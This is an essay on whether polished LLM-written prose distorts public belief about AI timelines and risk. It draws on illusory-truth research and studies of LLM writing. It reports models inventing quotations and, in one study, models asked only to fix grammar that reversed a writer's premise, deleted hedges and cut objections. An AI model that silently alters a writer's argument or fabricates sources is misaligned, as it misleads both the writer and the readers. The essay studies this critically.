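# Does fluent machine-written prose distort public reasoning about AI?

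## What the question is, and what would count as distortion

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that can write, edit and hold a conversation. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White et al., 2026) reports that more than a billion people use one every week, most often for help with writing. Some of that writing consists of essays, forum posts and reports on how soon AI will match human abilities and how dangerous it may be. An LLM can present almost any argument on these subjects in clear, well-ordered, confident prose, even if the argument is weak. The worry is that readers will then believe more of the argument than the evidence supports.

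Boudry (2026) argues in *Show Us the Prompts* that AI prose exploits readers' charity, the benefit of the doubt they normally give a writer. One of his examples is a speech by the rector of his university. It consisted of "grammatically impeccable platitudes" and four quotations, three of which ChatGPT had made up.

"Machine-written" means written or heavily edited by a model. LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the argument about AI risk, adopted a policy on such text after a growing number of posts began to look machine-written. Its updated rules define LLM output as text that a model wrote, even if a person later edited it, and text that a person wrote but a model substantially revised. The rules exclude light edits, as well as research help if the person does not borrow the model's wording. Grunewald (2026), in *Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive*,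 draws a similar line and accepts even a rewritten passage if a human deliberately approves or rejects each change. The distinction matters because results for wholly generated essays may not apply to essays in which a model only corrected the grammar.

### Polish and processing fluency

The word "fluent" can refer to a text's polish, meaning that its prose is correct, well organised, confident and professional-sounding. It can also refer to processing fluency, which is how easy the text feels to the reader to take in.

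Polished prose is often easy to read, but not always. A well-drafted legal opinion is polished but slow going for most people, while a misspelt note on a shop door saying that the owner will be back at five is easy. Ease also depends on things other than the prose, such as the typeface, how tired the reader is, whether the reader is working in a second language, and whether the claim is already familiar, so the same paragraph can feel easy to one reader and difficult to another.

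Machine-written prose could affect belief in two ways. Readers might mistake the ease of reading a claim for a sign that it is true. Or they might infer from the professional tone that a careful and knowledgeable person wrote the text, which was a more reasonable inference when good prose took some effort to write. Readers can make that inference even when the text is hard to follow. An experiment that prints a sentence in pale grey to make it harder to read tests the effect of ease, but provides little evidence about what readers infer about the author.

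### Timelines and risk estimates

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says in its briefing *AGI* that the term commonly means a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, though definitions vary.

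Definitions of AGI vary enough to change the answer to when it will arrive. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a scale described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Minimal AGI can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including devising new scientific theories, and Legg expected it three to six years after minimal AGI. For some time he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028. Digg reported that in late November 2026 he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at a provisional 65%.

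Others think AGI is already here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. Legg thought Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own definition of AGI, a system able to do most economically valuable cognitive work, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind founder, expects AGI in two to three years, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

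A different kind of disagreement is about what happens after the ability exists. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in capabilities, will limit how fast society is transformed. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Someone could accept both Legg's 65% and most of this essay, since Legg is forecasting an ability and Kapoor and colleagues are mainly describing its effects. A reader who finishes either text with only a vague sense that AI is "close" or "far off" has missed this distinction.

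People can disagree widely even when they forecast the same thing. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the forecasting group AI Futures Project estimated the chance that AI systems that improve AI research will set off a feedback loop strong enough to produce extreme superintelligence within about three years. Erdil put it at 10 to 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In an interview a few days earlier (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a one in three chance, if nothing slows development, of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

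An AI risk estimate, often called p(doom), is a probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), who was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50% and says the figure is not precise. These estimates need as much care as timelines do. Kokotajlo told Patel that humans will probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially, but in the same answer he rejected the suggestion that everyone will probably be dead by then. An article that reported this only as a high p(doom) would omit the condition about slowing down and the difference between losing control and dying.

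### How far an argument should move a reader

Warranted belief change is the change in belief that the evidence in a text justifies, whatever its style. Probability theory has a standard way to express it, the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that an essay reports an observation that people would make 60% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false. The ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. To use it, the reader converts a starting probability into odds and multiplies:

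new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A reader who gives some claim about AI a 10% probability has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.5 gives 1 to 6, so the essay justifies raising the probability to one in seven, or about 14%.

Now suppose the reader finishes the essay at 20%. The odds are then 1 to 4, which is 2.25 times the starting odds, so the reader has acted as if the ratio were 2.25. The evidence accounts for a factor of 1.5, and the remaining factor of 1.5 came from something else.

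That something could be style, but the reader may instead have trusted a famous name or believed a statistic that the model invented. The reader may also have counted the same evidence twice. Someone who met the observation in an earlier essay and now treats it as new multiplies the odds by 1.5 twice, which gives exactly 2.25. Ten articles that restate one observation still justify a single factor of 1.5, but a reader who counted all ten as independent would multiply the odds by more than 57. Double counting is a real concern when text is easy to produce, but it comes from the quantity of text, not its polish. To isolate the effect of style, an experimenter has to hold the evidence fixed and change only the wording.

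The gap in percentage points also depends on where the reader starts. A reader who starts at 50% should move to 60% on a ratio of 1.5, but moves to about 69% if they apply a ratio of 2.25. The excess factor is 1.5, as before, but the overshoot is nine points instead of six. An average shift in points is therefore an incomplete measure of distortion unless the starting beliefs are also reported.

Grunewald complains that AI writing is "vague and wrong in hard-to-notice ways". A vague sentence, such as one saying that progress is rapid and many experts are concerned, is about as likely to appear in an essay whether the essay's conclusion is true or false. Its likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and it should not change anyone's confidence in the conclusion. The mere existence of a well-written case is also very weak evidence for the side it favours if anyone can get a model to produce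 one for either side.

Not every effect of good prose is distortion, because clearer writing can also make readers' beliefs more accurate. If the essay with the ratio of 1.5 is so badly written that readers miss its point, they will stay at 10%. If a model then tidies it up and readers understand it and move to 14%, the polish has improved their beliefs. When readers of the polished and rough versions reach different estimates, we can conclude that style matters and that at least one group is wrong. To tell which group, we need to know how strong the evidence is. The example stipulates a ratio of 1.5, but most arguments about AI timelines have no agreed figure.

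### What the worry needs

For machine-written prose to distort public reasoning about AI, four things have to hold together.

1. Machine-written prose is common in the debate about AI. If it makes up a small part of what people read on the subject, its effect on public belief will be small even if each text is very persuasive.
2. It differs from the prose people would otherwise have written, in ways that readers respond to. A model that fixes commas probably changes nothing that matters here. One that removes hedges or adds confident summaries might.
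3. Readers then move further than the evidence warrants.
4. The errors do not cancel out.

If any one of these conditions fails, the worry about public reasoning is unfounded, although individual readers may still be misled. The conditions also call for quite different evidence. Researchers have to measure how many machine-written articles there are separately from whether anyone believes them, by counting articles for the first and running persuasion experiments for the second.

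The effects of polish on opposing arguments are less likely to cancel than it sounds, because they cancel only for readers who see both sides. Suppose polish makes every argument shift a reader's odds by an extra factor of 1.5, in whichever direction the argument points. A reader who meets one polished argument for a claim and one against it multiplies the odds by an extra 1.5 and then divides them by 1.5, and ends up where the evidence alone would have led. Readers who each see only one side will be pushed apart, so the average belief can look accurate even when few individual beliefs are. If one camp uses models more than the other, or publishes more with them, the average shifts as well.

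### Why questions about AI may be exposed

In most fields, people eventually find out which arguments were wrong. A weather forecaster who writes beautifully but is usually wrong loses readers within weeks. Many claims about AI, including those about extinction risk, can't be checked against events in time to be useful. Irving thinks that the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, and that the most basic disputes will stay open until it is too late to change course.

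Readers can't fall back on expert consensus either. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that named researchers' estimates of p(doom) run from 99% to effectively zero. Few people can check the steps of the arguments themselves. Erdil and Kokotajlo differ mainly over how far AI systems with a fixed supply of computing power could keep speeding up AI research, and specialists with the same evidence disagree about this. An outsider reading a fluent page on either side has little to judge it by except the prose. The shifting definitions make this worse, because a smooth paragraph can move from minimal AGI to superintelligence without the reader noticing.

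This makes exposure plausible but doesn't establish it. Readers who know that experts disagree might become harder to persuade. Part of the subject also gets tested, because forecasts over a year or two can be scored. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a set of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Most, including Todd's own, had predicted slower progress than occurred, while AI company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic.

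That is also a reason to take the opposite error seriously. Over those 18 months, someone who dismissed every confident article about rapid progress as hype would have done worse than someone who believed a good part of what they read. Prose that sounds machine-written could encourage this kind of dismissal. In *How To Write With An LLM*, Ptacek and Ptacek (2026) think that much of an audience takes a model's paragraph "not as writing but as output", however hard the author has worked to make it sound human. They offer this as advice to writers and give no measurements. If they are right, a sound argument worth a factor of 1.5, which should move such a reader from 10% to 14%, leaves them at 10%. Readers may also dismiss a human author whose style merely resembles a model's. The same person could make both mistakes, believing machine-written text too readily when it passes for human and too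 little when it doesn't.

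## Laboratory experiments on ease of reading and judged truth

If ease of reading makes people too willing to believe, it should do so even when a text only states a claim. Psychologists have tested this for almost fifty years, mostly with one-line trivia statements. These statements contain no argument, so experimenters can make them easier to read without changing the evidence. None of the experiments below used prose about AI, but they show whether ease of reading alone can change belief, and roughly by how much.

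### Clear print and repeated statements

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Half named well-known cities and half named obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which are easy to read on a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the harder statements true at chance level and the easier ones true significantly more often than chance. The colour of the print is not evidence of whether a statement is true, so any belief it added was a mistake.

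The other standard method is repetition. *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) describes the 1977 experiment by Hasher and colleagues that started this line of work. Participants rated their confidence in 60 statements in each of three sessions, held two weeks apart. Some were true ("Lithium is the lightest of all metals") and some false ("The People's Republic of China was founded in 1947"). A few statements reappeared in the second or third session. The more often participants had seen a statement, the more confident they were that it was true, whether it was true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In later experiments, participants usually read a set of statements first, often while doing an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting each one is, and then judge the truth of a mixture of old and new ones.

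### Why ease can feel like truth

In Schwarz's explanation, people judge a claim by asking whether others believe it, whether it fits what they already know, whether it is coherent, whether much evidence supports it, and whether its source is trustworthy. They can answer any of these questions slowly, for instance by looking up a survey to find out what others believe, or quickly, by going by how easy the claim is to take in. The quick way often works because familiar and coherent claims are easier to take in. It goes wrong because people notice the ease or difficulty but not its cause, so a reader who slept badly can mistake the effects of tiredness for a sign that an argument is incoherent.

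Prose that is easy to read may also lead people to accept errors, less by persuading them than by giving them no reason to stop and check. Song and Schwarz asked participants how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, after warning them that some questions might have no correct answer. When the question was in a clear black font, 88% missed that the ark was Noah's and answered "two", compared with 52% when it was in a grey brush script.

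Later work on fonts makes that result look less secure. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled a well-known experiment, in which a hard-to-read font had seemed to help people with trick arithmetic questions, with 16 attempts to repeat it. The font made no difference to how many problems people solved. Arithmetic puzzles differ from the Moses question, but a hard-to-read font is supposed to help with both through the same mechanism.

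Some psychologists doubt that ease explains the results of the repetition experiments either. *Illusory implications* describes an older proposal that people believe any idea they entertain and have to "unbelieve" it afterwards. According to another rival, the referential theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions, and people judge a statement true when it matches those links. Unkelbach and Rom tested this with pairs of contradictory statements. Participants who had read that *Othello* was Verdi's last opera later responded faster to the claim that *Falstaff* was, a sign that it had become easier to process, but they believed it less.

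This dispute matters for machine-written prose because, if repetition works by building links in memory, we can infer little from its effects about how readers judge a well-written sentence whose claim is new to them. The relevant experiments would then be those that change how a statement looks or sounds, and their results are weaker.

### Print does less than repetition

Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, compared the effects of repeated content and visual contrast on judged truth. Participants first read 28 trivia statements, then rated the truth of 56 statements on a scale from 1 to 6. Half of the 56 paraphrased the earlier statements, and the rest were new. Half of the 56 also appeared in high contrast, and the rest in low contrast. In the first experiment, repeated content averaged 4.52 and new content 4.09, while high-contrast statements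 averaged 4.36 and low-contrast ones 4.26.

These ratings can be roughly converted into the terms of the previous section by treating 1 on the scale as a probability of 0%, 6 as 100%, and the steps between as equal. On this conversion, repetition raised the average from 62% to 70%, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, and higher print contrast raised it from 65% to 67%, a ratio of about 1.1. In the second experiment, where each statement vanished before participants learned what they had to judge, the ratios were about 2.1 for repetition and 1.2 for contrast. People do not treat a six-point scale as a probability, so these figures give only the order of magnitude. But repeating a statement without support seems to sway people about as much as a modest piece of real evidence, and clear print seems to sway them much less.

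Vogel and colleagues conclude that people rely on ease of understanding when they judge truth and on ease of seeing when they judge beauty. A reviewer of a later meta-analysis objected to this kind of inference in comments that the journal published as a *Peer Review File*. The reviewer pointed out that researchers must first make sure the clear print and the repetition felt equally easy before they can compare the two types of ease. Otherwise they have only shown that one particular change of colour had less effect than one particular repetition.

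Print contrast may have no dependable effect. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two online studies in which statements switched between high and low contrast. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast did make reading easier, but they did not judge those statements truer. Pictures have had mixed results. Schwarz describes an experiment in which a portrait of the singer Nick Cave made people more likely to accept that he was alive, and also more likely to accept that he was dead. But in two large preregistered studies reported in *Repetition increases belief in food and nutrition (mis)information* (2025), a picture that offered no evidence had no significant effect on belief in claims about food, while repetition raised belief in both correct and incorrect claims.

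A few experiments come closer to testing the effects of editing prose than those that varied ink or pictures. Schwarz cites one in which aphorisms seemed truer when they rhymed than when they made the same point without rhyme, and others in which people trusted a claim more if its speaker had an easily understood accent or an easily pronounced name. These results suggest that the form of a sentence can matter, but the research behind them is much smaller than the research on repetition.

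### How large the repetition effect is

Researchers report such effects as a standardised difference, written *d* or *g*, which is the gap between two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings. Dechêne and colleagues (2010) statistically pooled 51 studies in the first meta-analysis. The effect was 0.39 when they compared ratings of the same statement the first and second time people encountered it, and 0.50 when they compared repeated statements with new ones in the same test.

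Henderson, Westwood and Simons tried to update this work in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (2021), but gave up because many of the original papers did not report how much the ratings varied, which is needed to calculate a standardised effect. Dechêne and colleagues had estimated the missing variation for 23 of their 51 studies from the other studies. Henderson and colleagues also worried about publication bias, since journals publish successful experiments more readily than failed ones, which inflates the average effect.

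Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found clear signs that small studies with weak results were missing. The uncorrected effect was 0.57, according to the *Supplementary Information*, and correcting for the missing studies reduced it to 0.37. They had to estimate the spread of the ratings in over a third of cases, but other assumptions about these missing values gave corrected effects between 0.35 and 0.44. The correction also works less well when studies differ as much as these do. The existence of the effect therefore looks secure, though its exact size remains uncertain.

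With an effect of 0.37, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. This assumes that both sets of ratings follow bell curves with equal spread. For comparison, Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 67 articles and found that people rate true news as more accurate than false news by a *d* of 1.12. The table converts both results, and some of the subgroups in Ye and colleagues, in the same way.

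| Comparison | Effect | How often the first outrates the second |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated v new, all studies | 0.37 | 60% |
| Repeated v new, opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 63% |
| Repeated v new, news headlines | 0.17 | 55% |
| Repeated v new, after judging truth at first reading | 0.10 | 53% |
| True v false news (Pfänder and Altay) | 1.12 | 79% |

Whether a news item is true thus affects its rating about three times as much as repetition affects the rating of a typical statement. Many arguments about AI are too hard to check for this safeguard to work, and they resemble the materials on which repetition has a strong effect. In a second paper, *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) found that the effect is usually larger for ambiguous statements. The figure of 0.47 for opinions and marketing claims is consistent with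 this, although it rests on only 12 results and does not differ significantly from the figure for trivia.

### When the effect shrinks

Ye and colleagues found that the effect of repetition on judged truth depends heavily on what people do when they first read a statement. The effect was 0.47 when participants merely read the statements, but only 0.10, and possibly zero, when they judged whether each one was true. Someone who asks whether a claim about AI is right when they first read it should therefore be less easily swayed when they see it again, though Ye and colleagues note that this protection seems to fade after about two days.

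A timely warning probably reduces the repetition effect somewhat, though the evidence on warnings is harder to interpret. Across all the studies they analyzed, Ye and colleagues found no significant difference between participants who had been told to expect false statements and those who had not. But for almost half of the results, they could not tell whether the original researchers had given a warning at first exposure, and the studies differed in many other ways. An experiment that assigns the warning at random is a better test. Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026), in *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, told some participants that half of the statements were false. This lowered the credibility of repeated statements but not of new ones, so the repetition effect shrank. Earlier work by Jalbert and colleagues found that a warning helps if people get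 it at first exposure, but has no effect if they get it only just before judging the statements.

Wording within the statement can also matter. The *Supplementary Information* reports an exploratory analysis in which phrases such as "it is unlikely that" eliminated the repetition effect (0.01, compared with 0.43 for statements with no cue). Phrases such as "it is certain that" did not increase it (0.16, with a wide margin of error). Each number is based on ten results or fewer, so they suggest only tentatively that a writer or model may do more harm by deleting an expression of doubt than by adding one of confidence.

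Ease of reading also loses its influence when people notice its source. Schwarz cites experiments in which drawing attention to an awkward font removed its effect on judgment. Similarly, readers might set a text's smoothness aside and look at the argument if they think the text is smooth because a model wrote it, but they have no reason to do so if they don't suspect a model.

People also notice changes in ease more than a steady level, so an easy statement gains the most credibility when it follows a difficult one. Schwarz and the reviewer both hold that the effects are larger when participants judge a mixture of items than when each person judges only one kind. Ye and colleagues could not test this conclusively, because only five of their 366 results came from experiments in which separate groups saw repeated and new statements. Those five averaged 0.17, with a plausible range for the true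 value of −0.28 to 0.61. If Schwarz is right, polished text about AI has the greatest advantage while many competing texts are still hard to read, and it should lose that advantage once nearly every article is polished.

Expertise might seem the obvious protection, but it may not be. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised belief even in statements that participants knew to be false, and compared two models of what was going on. In one model people search their memory first and fall back on ease only if they find nothing. In the other they go by ease first, and consult their knowledge only when they are not relying on ease. Let *K* be the probability that a person retrieves the right answer, *F* the probability of relying on ease, and *G* the probability of guessing "true". The chance of accepting a false statement is then:

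knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose a fairly well-informed person has *K* at 0.6 and *G* at 0.5, and repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.3. The chance of accepting a falsehood then rises from 22% to 26% if knowledge comes first, and from 28% to 44% if ease comes first. The ease-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data better. Schmidt and Heck (2026), in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, ran three further experiments and also found that people were worse at telling true from false among statements they had seen before. But they could not rule out the knowledge-first model, which still fits if people know different amounts about true and false statements. They add that *F* may reflect recognition or familiarity as well as ease. AI specialists may not be immune to the effect, though the experiments do not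 show that they are as susceptible as everyone else.

### From statements to whole texts

An essay gives readers much more to judge than a single line of trivia does, including its reasons, its sources and whether it contradicts itself. Vogel and colleagues suggest that people rely on a weak cue mainly when no better one is available, which would make ease of reading less important in longer texts. Ease could also matter more in longer texts, if a thousand fluent words leave a stronger impression than ten, and trivia experiments cannot show which is true.

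Studies of popular science provide more direct evidence. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy*, Scharrer and colleagues (2017) gave laypeople real science articles, some written for the public and some for experts. Readers agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their own judgment of them. The researchers call this the easiness effect. The added confidence is the more worrying result for the debate about AI, because a clear article on why an intelligence explosion is likely, or impossible, could leave a newcomer feeling able to settle a question on which Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree.

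The study does not show that ease of reading by itself caused the agreement. Articles for the public also tend to leave out qualifications and details of method, so the two groups of readers saw different evidence. More agreement is not always a mistake, since readers who cannot follow an expert article have not had a chance to be convinced by it. How much readers should agree depends on how good the science was.

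Elaborate wording that makes a text harder to read can lower readers' opinion of the writer. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) replaced ordinary words in essays with longer synonyms. Readers judged the writers of the more complex versions to be less intelligent, whatever the quality of the original essay. A hard-to-read font had the same effect. But when the difficulty had an obvious and irrelevant cause, readers overcorrected and gave the writer too much credit. Elaborate prose from a model might therefore make an argument less convincing. The direction of the effect depends on whether model prose is easy to read, which the next section discusses.

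The overcorrection Oppenheimer found is a risk for readers who try to allow for the polish of machine-written prose. They know that the smoothness means little, but not how much it has affected them, so they cannot tell how much to correct for it. Some will correct too much and undervalue a good argument.

### When ease is a reasonable guide

Trusting ease is not foolish in general. Suppose that true claims feel easy 80% of the time, because people have usually met them or something like them before, and that false claims feel easy 20% of the time. Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the odds calculation in the previous section, then gives ease a likelihood ratio of its own:

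P(easy | true) / P(easy | false) = 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

A reader who is 50% confident in a claim and has no other information should become 80% confident if the claim is easy to read. This philosophical defence of fluency as a cue to truth assumes that most of what the reader has encountered is true. If people hear falsehoods more often than truths, the likelihood ratio falls below 1, and they should trust a familiar claim less than an unfamiliar one.

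When polished prose is easy to produce, ease of reading becomes weaker evidence of truth, even if nobody tells more lies. In an invented example, true claims feel easy to read 80% of the time and false ones 20%. If a model smooths half of the difficult claims, whether or not they are true, those figures rise to 90% and 60%, and the ratio between them falls from 4 to 1.5. A reader who starts out 50% confident in a claim should now become only 60% confident when it feels easy, but one who keeps the old habit still goes to 80%. If the model smooths everything, the ratio is 1 and ease is no longer evidence of truth. Whatever the exact percentages, ease loses its value as evidence when false claims become as easy to read as true ones, and the harm depends on how quickly readers adjust.

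*The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which believing repeated statements more makes people more accurate, provided that the source is usually, but not always, truthful. The paper also reports an experiment with 4,947 people, some of whom saw mostly true statements and some mostly false ones. Repetition increased belief much less among those who saw mostly false statements. Most of that group showed no effect, and some believed repeated statements less.

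Ye and colleagues, however, found that the share of true statements made no difference across their studies. The single experiment is better evidence because it varied the share deliberately while holding other things fixed. The two results are also compatible if people adjust only when they can tell that many of the statements are false. Most trivia experiments use statements whose truth participants cannot guess, so participants will not notice when many are false. Readers of arguments about AI timelines often cannot recognise false claims either.

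People can learn to treat ease of reading as a sign of falsehood. Vogel and colleagues describe a study in which Unkelbach (2007) trained participants on statements where clear print went with falsehood. Afterwards, participants judged repeated statements less likely to be true, as if they had learned to distrust every kind of ease. But when Silva and colleagues varied print and repetition together, participants reversed only the cue they had been trained on, distrusting clear print while still trusting repetition. Similarly, a reader who has learned to distrust a chatbot's typical phrases could dismiss a sound argument that contains them and still believe a bad one because it has become familiar.

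### Many texts from one model

Repetition is the best supported of these effects, so the claims that models repeat may matter more than the sentences they polish. The wording need not be identical. Vogel and colleagues repeated content only in paraphrase, and Ye and colleagues found no sign that paraphrases work less well than exact copies. If many people ask one model to explain why AGI is near and it tends to give the same reasons, someone who reads several of the resulting posts is in much the same position as a participant who reads a reworded statement.

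EBSCO's *Illusory truth effect* describes a 2020 study that repeated statements up to 27 times. Belief increased most at the second encounter and little after that. So people do not behave like the imaginary reader who counted ten articles with the same observation as independent evidence. Ten restatements probably increase belief more than two do, but not five times as much.

Repetition can also make an opinion seem more widely held. Schwarz reports an experiment by Weaver and colleagues in which participants watched a recording of a group discussion and then estimated what percentage of people shared a certain opinion. Those who heard the opinion once estimated 57%, and those who heard it from three different speakers estimated 72%. That increase is sensible, since three people are better evidence of a common view than one. But participants who heard the same speaker say it three times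 estimated 67%, an increase two thirds as large.

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, studied a case closer to online argument. Participants read several reports that agreed with one another. For some participants, the reports drew on separate original sources, and for others, they all drew on the same one. Both groups were equally confident in the conclusion, even right after saying that independent sources are more believable.

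The participants in that experiment could have seen that the reports shared a source. Readers of machine-written posts usually can't, because each post carries a different person's name and nothing shows that the same model supplied the argument. Whether such agreement misleads depends on what the model contributed. If three researchers reached a view separately and used a model only to write it up, a reader is right to count three opinions. But if the model suggested the view to all three and none of them checked it, their posts amount to a single source.

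## What language models change when they write or edit

Much machine-written prose is polished but not easy to read. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that Carrasco-Farré found in 2024 that arguments by LLMs were more complex and less readable than arguments by people. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) reports that the models in that comparison also used more complicated grammar and more moral language. If this is typical, ease of reading is unlikely to be the main reason anyone believes a machine-written argument too readily.

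### Dense sentences and stock phrases

To find what sets machine prose apart, Reinhart and colleagues gave six models 500 words of human writing, had each model write the next 500, and counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features. According to the summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did. An example is "raising fears of a race" in "The company doubled its spending, raising fears of a race". The models also used 1.5 to 2 times as many nominalisations, which turn verbs or adjectives into nouns, as in "the acceleration of progress" for "progress accelerated". Both constructions fit more information into each sentence.

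Scientific writing shows a weaker version of the same pattern. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more complex syntax and a denser vocabulary in text that LLMs had modified, but the difference was modest. Given one modified text and one unmodified text, a statistical model using features like these would pick out the modified one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

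Other habits should make machine prose easier to read. LLMs use a smaller vocabulary and repeat more phrases than people do, according to *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026). In its larger collections of text, "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the machine writing and 870 times in the human writing. Readers probably read such familiar phrases quickly, even when the rest of the sentence is dense.

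Models also tend to lengthen what they rewrite. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) told four models to paraphrase persuasive passages without changing the content or the level of persuasion. The human passages in their data averaged 72 words and 452 characters, while the paraphrases averaged 79 words and 538 characters. The paraphrases had 10% more words, and their words were longer, at about 6.8 characters each instead of 6.3.

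In Oppenheimer's study, readers thought less of writers who used needlessly long words, so heavy prose may make a machine-written argument somewhat less credible. But noun-heavy sentences are typical of academic and official writing, so a newcomer to the debate about AI timelines might think an expert wrote the text.

### Essays written with a model's help

Changes to style matter more if the model also changes the argument. To test whether models do this, Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 native English speakers living in the United States each write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 writers to a group that could use a chatbot, GPT-4o mini, however they liked, and the other 45 to write without one. Of the 55, 28 generated less than 40% of their text with the chatbot, including 12 who refused to let it generate any. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

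The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o, classify each essay as answering yes, answering no, or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among the heavy users than among the people without a chatbot. If 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, for example, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been neutral.

The trial doesn't prove that the chatbot caused all of this. It randomly assigned access to the chatbot, but participants decided how much to rely on it, and those with no firm opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write for them. Light users wrote essays similar to those of people without a chatbot, which fits either explanation.

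Heavy users said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice. Yet they were about as satisfied with the result as people who wrote unaided, so dissatisfaction is unlikely to stop them from using language models.

The heavy users' essays also contained half as many pronouns and a third more adjectives. They cited statistics and expert opinion more often, while unaided writers more often used personal experience. Statistics and expert opinion make an essay look better supported, but readers can't tell from the prose whether the statistics are real and relevant.

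A drift towards neutrality in machine-written arguments about AI is a distortion, though not the one most people fear. Suppose one person thinks AGI is close and another thinks it is decades away, both for good reasons, and both have a model do the writing, which produces a balanced overview. Their readers will get less evidence than the two writers had and will think opinion is more undecided than it is.

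### Edits to finished essays

Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether writers keep control of their argument when a language model edits their draft. They used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on every draft, and the students had then revised their own work. To compare the models' edits with the students' revisions, the researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five instructions that ranged from correcting the grammar to expanding the ideas.

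The researchers measured changes in content with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that software assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. The students' revisions shifted their essays' embeddings a little, in many directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further and mostly in the same direction, into a region where no human essay had been. Embeddings also reflect wording and tone, so these shifts don't measure changes in meaning alone.

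When asked for a general revision, the models used 57 to 90% more adjectives and 40 to 60% fewer pronouns, while the students typically changed their use of each type of word by less than 5%. The models' versions also contained 37 to 54% more positive words and 24 to 38% more negative ones, so the essays became more emotional as well as more formal.

A grammar edit can damage an argument. In one case, a student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Claude Haiku, asked to revise for grammar, changed the premise to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which is close to the opposite. It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, so the argument no longer made sense. It also made that conclusion firmer by deleting "perhaps", and took the benefits for granted by adding that the country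 would be unready only until it could introduce the cars efficiently and enjoy their advantages.

Another student's opening paragraph listed four arguments for self-driving cars and four against, then concluded in favour of the cars. GPT-5 mini kept the benefits and the conclusion but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. A reader of the new version therefore has less reason to doubt the conclusion. If a model did this to an essay about AI risk, the edited version would justify a larger change in readers' beliefs than the writer's own evidence did.

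Abdulhai and colleagues say that models frequently change a writer's conclusion, though they support this with examples rather than a count. They also say that the edits pushed these essays towards supporting self-driving cars. One topic isn't enough to establish a general bias towards new technology.

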